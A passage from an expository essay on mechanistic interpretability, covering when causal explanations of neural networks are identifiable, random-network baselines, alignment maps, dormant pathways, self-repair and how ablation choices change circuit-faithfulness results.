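4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

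The result covers interventions that use values the network or the algorithm reaches on some input, including values reached after earlier swaps. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if we ignore numerical rounding. Network A without its idle unit doesn't meet that assumption, which is why network B's explanation could not be fitted to it.

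The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. Since a layer's activations identify the input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in one coordinate, while the spare coordinates hold the rest of the information. After a swap, the map converts the altered coordinates back into activations. The map can be built so that these activations make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's predicted output, because the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

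The alignment map can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting, because building the map requires perfect information about both the network and the algorithm. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

They therefore tried to learn the maps. One experiment used the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the obvious algorithm fit the third layer of a trained network substantially worse than earlier layers, which might suggest that the intermediate results are no longer there. With flexible non-linear maps, the fit was close to perfect in every layer.

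Flexible maps also reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. But for one proposed algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% in a trained network whichever kind of map Sutter and colleagues used. They suspect their maps were still not flexible enough.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers found a near-perfect fit between this algorithm and randomly initialised models of every size they tried. These models can't complete the sentences, so they can't be using the algorithm for this task.

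They also followed the largest model, with 410 million parameters, through training. It began to perform the task after about 3,000 steps. The most flexible map fitted almost perfectly from the beginning, but the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. This makes the linear map look like the better guide to what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map's accuracy was also sometimes higher than the model's, so the map may have learned some of the task itself.

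This is the dilemma in the paper's title. We may miss information that a network stores non-linearly if we allow only linear maps, but we learn nothing from a perfect fit if we allow any map, and we have no principled way to choose a limit in between. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough classifier can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations, and they never fully resolved it.

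### Comparing a network with a random one

A perfect fit to an untrained network is one example of how an analysis can appear to find something that isn't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. This happened because the analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

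*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness. In one demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the correlations. It is harder to deal with effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would produce.

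The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify the questions the explanation has to answer, the explanations they will consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

where C is the network with its inputs, q is a randomly chosen question, q(C) is the true answer and S_e(q) is the answer that e gives. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the smallest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore.

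Suppose the candidate explanations of network A are its own equations and those of network B. Both have zero error on questions about ordinary inputs, but only network A's equations still have zero error if we also ask what happens when we overwrite the hidden unit. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case of this measure in which every question is about a swap and each answer is either right or wrong.

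*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits about equally well, not just the one their method found. They should also repeat the analysis on networks that lack the supposed mechanism, such as copies with random weights. Twenty such copies can be enough, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

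The comparison with random networks partly resolves the dilemma about alignment maps. The flexible maps fitted Pythia equally well before and after training, so their success on the trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The linear map fitted much better after training, which is at least some evidence that it did. We can therefore prefer linear maps here because of how they behave on a network known to lack the mechanism, without assuming that all information is stored linearly.

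But this remedy removes only explanations that fit a random network as well as the trained one. Two incompatible explanations could both fit the trained network far better than a random one, and this may be true of many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and calls comparison with random networks a low bar. To distinguish between the remaining explanations, we have to ask questions to which they give different answers.

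### When two interpretations are equivalent

To count explanations, we need to know when two are the same. The two descriptions of XOR that differ only in swapping 0 and 1 should presumably count as one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

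By this standard, the explanations of networks A and B are not equivalent, because network A without its idle unit implements only its own explanation, although with the unit it can implement both. The test still depends on which ways of matching an algorithm to a network are allowed. Sun and Toneva accept this and define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that a definition without one gives pathological results.

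Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so they developed an approximate test called Congruity. It compares two networks without requiring anyone to say what algorithm either of them uses:

1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, so that the variant should have the same interpretation.
2. Check whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear function can turn one into the other.
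3. Repeat this many times. The score is close to 1 if a network resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other network, and close to 0 if it always resembles its own variants more.

They tested the method on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that used the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar the algorithms are, at least when we already know which algorithm each network uses.

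They also applied it to language models that complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Other researchers had concluded that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one that is many times larger.

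Congruity doesn't entirely avoid the earlier problems. To make the variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts belong to the circuit, and Méloux and colleagues showed that a network can have many circuits. Measuring similarity with linear functions also requires an assumption about how networks store information. A high score suggests that whatever explains one network explains the other, but there may be more than one such explanation.

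### Restricting the alignment map

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only some alignment maps. Linear maps are the usual choice, and there is a reasonable argument for them. Each layer starts by combining activations linearly, so it can easily use information that is stored linearly. Information that only an elaborate function can extract may be of little use to the network itself.

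Allowing only linear maps may exclude too much. Researchers have found small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, encoding each symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern. Large language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, but it is less clear that this case requires non-linear maps, since a linear map can pick out the plane containing the circle.

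Requiring maps to be linear may also exclude too little. The map that fitted network B's explanation to network A is linear, since v is a sum and difference of activations. We could exclude v by also requiring that a map use only activations that affect the output, because v includes the activation of the idle unit, which doesn't. This resembles the objection to citing the birth control pills. But the added requirement would exclude few maps in a large trained network, where most activations probably affect the output at least slightly.

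*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that implementing a computation is trivial if it only requires some mapping between the states of a physical system and those of the computation. Many philosophers thought that requiring the mapping to preserve causes and effects as well would solve the problem. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger argument for triviality, because Sutter's alignment maps do preserve the effects of interventions.

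They accept the conclusion about implementation. They see nothing wrong with the strange mappings for control, since anyone who had one could use the algorithm to predict the effect of every matching intervention. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we wanted to explain only a fixed set of inputs and outputs in one finished network. But we almost always want to know what the network will do on inputs we haven't tried or after further training, and a mapping that fits every case so far can fail to predict that.

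Suppose a child can say whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If she does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to do it when we replace the faces with up and down arrows that she can tell apart. If she fails, we have misidentified her method, or it is less general than we thought.

The results on language models support this test. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and it no longer fitted well when they tested it on sentences with other names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might be asked the same question about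 prices in Turkish lira.

Testing on new inputs seems a better restriction than linearity, because it penalises the overfitting that makes the theorem possible. It doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, though. Sutter and colleagues' maps did generalise to new examples of the kind they were trained on, so the result of such a test depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training examples. In network A with its idle unit, both explanations hold for all positive inputs, so no new positive input will distinguish them.

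### Preferring the simplest explanation

We could also choose the simplest of the explanations that fit. In network A, this favours h, which is one activation, over v, which combines three. Simplicity also helps explain how a network can make mistakes. Suppose a network almost always compares two pairs correctly but treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair fits the network perfectly, but by that algorithm the network made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more despite fitting less well, because it lets us say that the network misrepresented the pair.

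However, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not leave a single explanation. They also question whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more unit. In some cases no measure of simplicity could help. Take a network that runs networks A and B side by side and averages their outputs:

y = ½(h + b) + ½(g + a)

We can work out the output on every input from either half alone. Exchanging a and b turns each half into the other, and the two are equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

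The complete explanation is that the network does both, so we don't have to choose. An interchange intervention on h confirms this, as it did for the network that averages two copies of network A, because neither half predicts the result alone. Some of the competing circuits in Méloux and colleagues' networks may also be parts of one redundant mechanism. A circuit passes their test if it can produce the behaviour alone, so the test can't distinguish a rival explanation from an incomplete one.

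### One true explanation or several

Realists about mechanisms hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that research should discover which. The example of the two halves supports them, since the apparent conflict disappeared once we described the whole network. A network also has one set of equations, which determines the result of every intervention. On this view, many explanations pass the tests because the tests are too weak. Realists still need evidence that singles out one algorithm, so they have the most reason to care about identifiability.

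Pluralists deny that there has to be one right way to divide a network into parts. Williams and colleagues criticise the idea that researchers should carve networks "at their joints". They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the true one. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while another explains the firing itself by describing how channels in the cell open and close. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

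This argument for pluralism is convincing about levels of description, since a description of an organ and a description of its cells can both be true. But it doesn't cover the cases that Méloux and colleagues counted. Two accounts of the same units at the same level, offered for the same purpose, can contradict each other about what will happen under some intervention, and then at most one is correct.

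The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention, may be a closer parallel. They describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, the descriptions of network A in terms of h and v can be translated exactly into each other, so we can use either to predict the effect of any intervention correctly, as long as we translate the intervention too. A realist could say that h is the real variable because it is what the network computes, but a pluralist can answer that someone who wants to control the output has no reason to care which variable is real.

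*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a compromise in which researchers choose which questions an explanation should answer and what form it may take, but the best explanation is then a matter of fact. This lets explanations serve different purposes without allowing contradictory answers to the same question. Two research groups who disagree about a network should therefore first check whether they are asking the same question.

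### What would settle the matter

If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, we can test them by carrying it out. This would settle many of the disagreements in Méloux and colleagues' small networks, including whether a unit computes "not P" or "neither P nor Q". In a large network, these interventions are hard to find because nobody can list all the rival explanations first.

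Mathematicians could prove which sets of interventions are enough to determine an explanation of a given form. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes such a programme, which would let researchers know when other explanations remain possible despite a perfect score. Experiments could also test whether the number of explanations keeps falling as networks learn more tasks. Méloux and colleagues saw no further significant change beyond four logic gates, but a language model has to learn far more than that with limited space.

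Exact translations are different because no intervention on the finished network can give us a reason to prefer one over the other, though changing the network might. If we delete the idle unit from network A, the outputs stay the same and the explanation in terms of h still holds, but v no longer exists. Someone who expects to retrain or prune the network therefore has good reason to prefer h, but either explanation works if the network will stay as it is.

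## When interventions on a learned system mislead

When two explanations of a network disagree, we can often choose between them by overwriting an internal variable and seeing which explanation predicted the output. This shows how the altered network behaves, but most people who ask for an explanation want to know how the unaltered network works. The result can be correct for the altered network and still mislead us about the unaltered one.

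Woodward's account assumes that we can change one relation in a system and leave the others unchanged. A neural network meets the literal form of this assumption better than almost any other system, because software can overwrite the equation for one unit without changing the rest. But the other units then apply their usual equations to values they may never receive on an ordinary input. An explanation also usually cites relations much simpler than the network's own equations, and changing one of these simpler relations isn't guaranteed to leave the others intact.

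### Impossible states

In network A, h is never negative, so the output is never smaller than b. If we set h to −1 while b is 5, the output is 4, which no input with b = 5 can produce. This result is true of the equation y = h + b, but the network never enters that state.

In such a state, parts of a network that normally do nothing can affect the output. Suppose we add a unit r = ReLU(−h) to network A, so that y = h + b + r. On every input r is zero, and the network still returns the larger number. But if we set h to −1 with b at 5, r becomes 1 and the output is 5 instead of 4. Adding r also makes the alternative explanation of network A in terms of v fail. One of its swaps set h to −2 on the input (3, 5), and the output was 3, as the explanation predicted. With r in the network, the same swap gives 5, although the network's ordinary behaviour has not changed.

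A state can be impossible even if every value in it is ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed. If we take the first unit's value from (1, 0) and the second unit's value from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside any region except a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes.

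They also measured the problem in language models for three common methods, including distributed alignment search. With each method, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differ from each other. Some published experiments go much further and multiply a feature's strength by up to 15.

Leaving the natural range is often harmless. Suppose we swap the value h = 3 from the input (7, 4) into a run of network A on (3, 5), where the idle unit k = ReLU(a) is 3. No input gives h = 3, b = 5 and k = 3 together, because h = 3 and b = 5 require a = 8, which makes k = 8. But k has no effect on the output, so the network returns 8, just as it does on the input (8, 5). Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, or changes behaviour that nobody is measuring. They stress that whether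 a departure is harmful depends on the claim. A departure that doesn't affect the output can still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can produce exactly the predicted output by a route that the network never uses. Their smallest example has one input x and three hidden units:

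u₁ = x, u₂ = 0, u₃ = x

y = 2u₂ + u₃

The output equals x, and the signal travels through u₃. The unit u₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit u₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose we patch the sum u₁ + u₂ and leave u₃ and the difference u₁ − u₂ as they were. The base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

1. On the base, the units are (1, 0, 1), so the sum is 1 and the difference is 1.
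2. On the source, the sum is 5.
3. With a sum of 5 and a difference of 1, u₁ is 3 and u₂ is 2.
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch makes the network behave as if its input were 5 by combining the information u₁ carries about the input with the influence u₂ has on the output. The two are unconnected in an ordinary run, so it would be wrong to conclude from the patch that their sum carries the input to the output.

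Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, in which the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the hidden units of one layer contribute little to this representation. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in that layer that would switch the model's answer. They also searched for one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

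In the results below, the shift is the percentage fall in the model's preference for the right name. A shift above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The "readable part" of a direction is what remains after removing the component that the next weight matrix maps to zero.

| What they patched | Shift | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units in the layer | −8% | 0% |
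| Learned direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction in it removes almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappears when the patch keeps only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch activates a dormant pathway and that the apparent finding is an illusion. The direction they patch in the residual stream keeps most of its effect under the same test, and they regard it as a faithful finding.

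### Whether the effect is an illusion

Several developers of distributed alignment search disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They hold that these results are simply facts about how networks represent information. They applied the test to u₃, the unit that carries the signal in the small example. Its readable part is a mixture of u₂ and u₃, and by their calculation patching this part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching u₃ itself moves it to 5, so the test seems to reject the correct unit.

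This calculation uses the readable part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction at full length, which makes the output 5, so u₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say that using the full length would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network it removes the illusion. Wu and colleagues' wider point still holds, because the misleading direction also passes. The output depends only on the combination 2u₂ + u₃, so the readable part of any direction is that same combination, and patching it always gives the source's output. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, although it may in GPT-2, where the layer writes to 768 dimensions.

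Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch switched only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a shift of about 50% can mean the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently supplies half the shift matters even if it rarely switches the answer alone. Both points are fair, but neither explains why one direction has so much more effect than the whole layer.

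*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part separately add up, at least approximately, to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-unit network the sum is exact. Patching u₁ + u₂ raises the output by 4, patching u₁ − u₂ lowers it by 4, and patching u₃ raises it by 4, for a total of 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 layer, the part's effect is 46.7% and the whole's is −8%, so the remaining parts would have to contribute roughly −55%. An ordinary change of input changes all the parts together, so these opposing effects cancel.

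Large effects of this kind are common. On one benchmark, the typical score of distributed alignment search is two to three times the score for patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. The usual objective keeps improving as the effect gets larger, so training selects directions whose effects the network normally cancels. When they changed only the objective, so that the target was the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models for the last state before the output. Even the direction in the residual stream that Makelov and colleagues trust has a larger effect than the whole stream, so the size of its effect alone isn't evidence that it isolates the variable better.

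### How often an intervention works for the wrong reason

Nobody knows in advance which successful interventions on a real model used its normal mechanism. To create cases where this is known, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways do nothing on any prompt in the test set, much like r in network A. Liu and Chen could turn the pathways off and check whether an intervention still worked. They tried about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

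On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far altered activations lie from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting misleading interventions. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a success that relied on a planted pathway above one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the two measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. This fits the three-unit network, where patching the correct unit u₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and patching the misleading sum gives (3, 2, 1). Both states are impossible, but the correct patch lands further from the natural states.

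Liu and Chen's own test keeps every unit downstream of the intervention within the range it shows in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. In network A, this would hold r at zero. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, although a more elaborate version helped in some models. Liu and Chen consider the second case more informative because the first is close to what the test is designed to detect.

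Distributed alignment search was especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed units out of range, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. This makes sense if training selects whatever changes the output most.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the agreement task depended on such units, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The problem therefore seems uncommon in ordinary experiments on the older models, although the test often misses pathways that use unnatural combinations of ordinary values.

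### Compensation

A dormant pathway can also make an important variable look unimportant. Suppose we add two units to network A:

c₁ = h

c₂ = ReLU(h − c₁)

y = b + c₁ + c₂

On the input (6, 5), h and c₁ are both 1, c₂ is 0 and the output is 6. If we ablate c₁ by setting it to zero, c₂ becomes 1 and the output is still 6. On every ordinary input, c₁ carries the whole excess of a over b and c₂ is zero, yet the ablation suggests that c₁ does nothing.

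Woodward's assumption holds here in its literal form, since we changed one equation and left the rest alone. The equation for c₂ hides the effect. The simpler relation y = b + c₁ correctly describes every ordinary run, but it breaks under the ablation, where it wrongly predicts an output of 5.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports something similar in language models. When researchers ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly turns off units during training and so favours backups. The experiments also found that late layers of hidden units tend to lower the score of the most likely next token. If they lower it less after an ablation, that would also hide part of the damage.

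*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how complete the compensation is. The experimenters replaced the output of single attention heads in Pythia-1B with values from other inputs, using a million tokens of text. They compared the resulting change in the model's scores with the head's direct contribution, focusing on the 2% of tokens where that contribution was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was imperfect, so ablating them still had a small, noticeable effect. Similarly, if c₂ were only half as strong, removing c₁ would lower the output from 6 to 5.5. An ablation would then understate the importance of c₁ but still detect it.

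If we hold c₂ at its actual value of zero while we remove c₁, the output falls to 5, which reveals the full contribution of c₁. The same method helps with the two rocks and the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that the second rock to arrive never hit the bottle, the bottle survives when nobody throws the first rock, which identifies the first rock as the cause.

The drawback of this repair is that it overrides two equations instead of one. No ordinary input gives h = 1 with both c₁ and c₂ at zero, so preventing compensation moves the network further from the states it can normally reach. Which experiment we should run depends on what we want to know. An engineer who hopes to stop the behaviour by deleting c₁ needs the experiment that lets c₂ compensate, because it shows that the output stays at 6. Someone who wants to know how the network produced its 6 needs the experiment that holds c₂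 at zero.

### More than one cause

Holding other variables at their actual values is part of a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply it to the inputs of neural networks. A set of features causes a prediction if these conditions hold:

1. The features have the stated values and the network makes the prediction.
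2. Changing those features, perhaps while holding some others at their actual values, changes the prediction.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

A prediction can have several such causes. When network A receives (3, 5), its output is below 8. Raising either a or b alone to 9 would change this, so each is a minimal cause. In Strobel and colleagues' experiments, 68.7% of the tested predictions had more than one minimal cause. An explanation of a rejected loan that mentions only income, for example, may be correct but omit an equally good explanation based on expenses.

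The figure shows that finding one successful intervention is a poor reason to stop looking for others. It doesn't mean that the explanations conflict, since both causes of the output below 8 are real. But the figure concerns yes-or-no input features in small problems, and Strobel and colleagues assume that we already know how the features influence one another, so we can't infer from it how many causes we would find among the internal variables of a language model.

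Their work also shows impossible states in the inputs. In a case study of a United States food assistance programme, they compared their method with one that varies every feature independently. Ignoring the dependencies between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious according to their model of the dependencies.

### Results that depend on the test

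Researchers have to make several choices before they can ablate anything. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate units or the connections between them
- what value to substitute
- which positions in the text to alter
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to alter the circuit itself or everything outside it

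Published studies differ in which values they substitute and at which positions. The study that found GPT-2's circuit for the sentences with two names replaced the outputs of attention heads with their averages at specific positions. A study of how a model completes documentation for computer code substituted values from other inputs, and did so at all positions when evaluating the circuit.

Even in network A, these choices can change the conclusion. Suppose we want to test the claim that the direct path from b to the output is the whole circuit, so h is unnecessary. We draw a and b uniformly between 0 and 1 and ablate h in three ways.

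| Replacement for h | Average squared error | Outputs still exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/12 | 50% |
| Its average, 1/6 | 1/18 | 0% |
| Its value on a random input | 1/9 | 25% |

Replacing h with its average makes the circuit look best by the first measure and worst by the second. None of these results is wrong, because each is the answer to a different what-if question. But it is a mistake to report any one of them as the circuit's faithfulness, because the number also depends on how h is replaced and which measure is used.

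The result also depends on the inputs. Without its hidden unit, network A is always right on the lopsided distribution but right only half the time on the uniform one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that failures like this are common in research on language models. They cite a circuit that works on the test set but is brittle when the inputs change. They also cite steering, where a direction that lets a probe read a property accurately may still not reliably change the model's behaviour when added to its activations. They use these findings, which come from other people's experiments, to argue that researchers should match their claims more carefully to their evidence.

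One of their examples is a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often it refuses, we can conclude that the intervention has this effect under the conditions tested, but not that we have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist when users find new ways around the model's safeguards.

Woodward would probably accept much of this, because he requires a relation to be invariant only over some range of interventions. Galileo's law still explains short drops, although it fails for very long ones. Likewise, a circuit that works on one kind of sentence may explain how the model handles those sentences. But we can use Galileo's law safely because we know roughly where it fails, and researchers rarely know where a circuit fails.

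### Changing the input instead

One way to avoid impossible states is to change the input instead of overwriting anything inside the network. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) changes the input until the chosen units fall to zero and runs the unchanged network on the result, so some input produces each state along the way. The method makes the smallest change to the input that lowers the chosen units at equal rates.

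On the input (7, 5), h is 2 in network A. The smallest input change that brings h to zero is to lower a by 1 and raise b by 1, which gives the input (6, 6) and an output of 6. Overwriting h with zero on the original input gives an output of 5. The outputs differ because the new input also changes b, which affects the output directly. By Woodward's conditions, changing the input in this way is therefore not an intervention on h, just as a fall in air pressure is not an intervention on a barometer's reading.

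The method handles compensation. On (6, 5), it lowers c₁ to zero by moving the input to (5.5, 5.5). Then h is also zero, c₂ stays inactive and the output falls to 5.5. But c₁ and h are equal on every input, so changing the input cannot show which of them the output depends on. The only way to separate their effects is to overwrite one and leave the other unchanged.

As in the flagpole problem, the method also fails to show the direction of explanation. If we change the input to lower the output of network A, h may change too, although the output doesn't affect h. Bleher tested the method on small networks that decide which quarter of a plane contains a given point, and found links in both directions between later units and the earlier units that feed them. The method also found about as many links in some untrained networks as in trained ones, so the number of links isn't evidence that training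 produced them.

Another approach keeps the usual interventions but tries to make them more realistic. Grant and colleagues modified distributed alignment search to penalise unnatural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They present it as a first step, because it reduces harmless departures from natural activations as well as harmful ones. Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in later layers. In GPT-2 with planted pathways, this cut the share of successes that depended mainly on those pathways from nearly all to under 5%, but it did not remove the false successes when the search could not use the genuine signal.

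Controls can also show how much of an effect comes from the variable being studied. Patching the whole state provides a reference that involves no training, and a direction fitted to scrambled labels shows what the fitting procedure produces by itself. Eftekharizadeh adds that researchers should compare how much each intervention actually changes the activations. In a fourth model, the information about the expert's choice did pass one of these tests, but the result was hard to interpret because the real and scrambled interventions had changed the activations by different amounts.

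### Checking interventions against ordinary runs

We can sometimes check whether an intervention reveals how the untouched network works by looking for an input that produces the same state in an unmodified run. Suppose we swap h = 3 into a run of network A on (3, 5) and get 8. The input (8, 5) gives the same h and b without any intervention, and the output is again 8, so we have learned something about an ordinary run. No input gives h = −1 and b = 5, so we can't learn about ordinary behaviour from that swap. In a large model, finding an input that reproduces an altered state would be very difficult, and failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

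A more practical test, as with alignment maps, is to use the explanation to predict what the unaltered model will do on new inputs. An explanation based on a dormant pathway should give poor predictions, because the pathway plays no part in those runs. Researchers would still need interventions to distinguish networks that behave alike.

To find out how many published results are affected, researchers need a detector that works when every unit stays within its normal range. They could test one on planted pathways, then apply it to well-known circuits and learned directions in unmodified models. It would help if the original studies had stated which interventions and inputs their claims covered, because a claim about a circuit is hard to falsify if nobody has said where it should hold. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report growing calls for the field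 to make falsifiable and reproducible claims.

Makelov et al. and Wu et al. would still partly disagree even if they could perfectly detect which pathways ordinary inputs activate. They could agree that a pathway exists, that no ordinary input activates it and that a patch along a certain direction does, yet disagree about whether an explanation should include it. An explanation of the model's present behaviour can omit the pathway, but anyone who plans to steer the model or train it further has good reason to include it, because either change could activate it.
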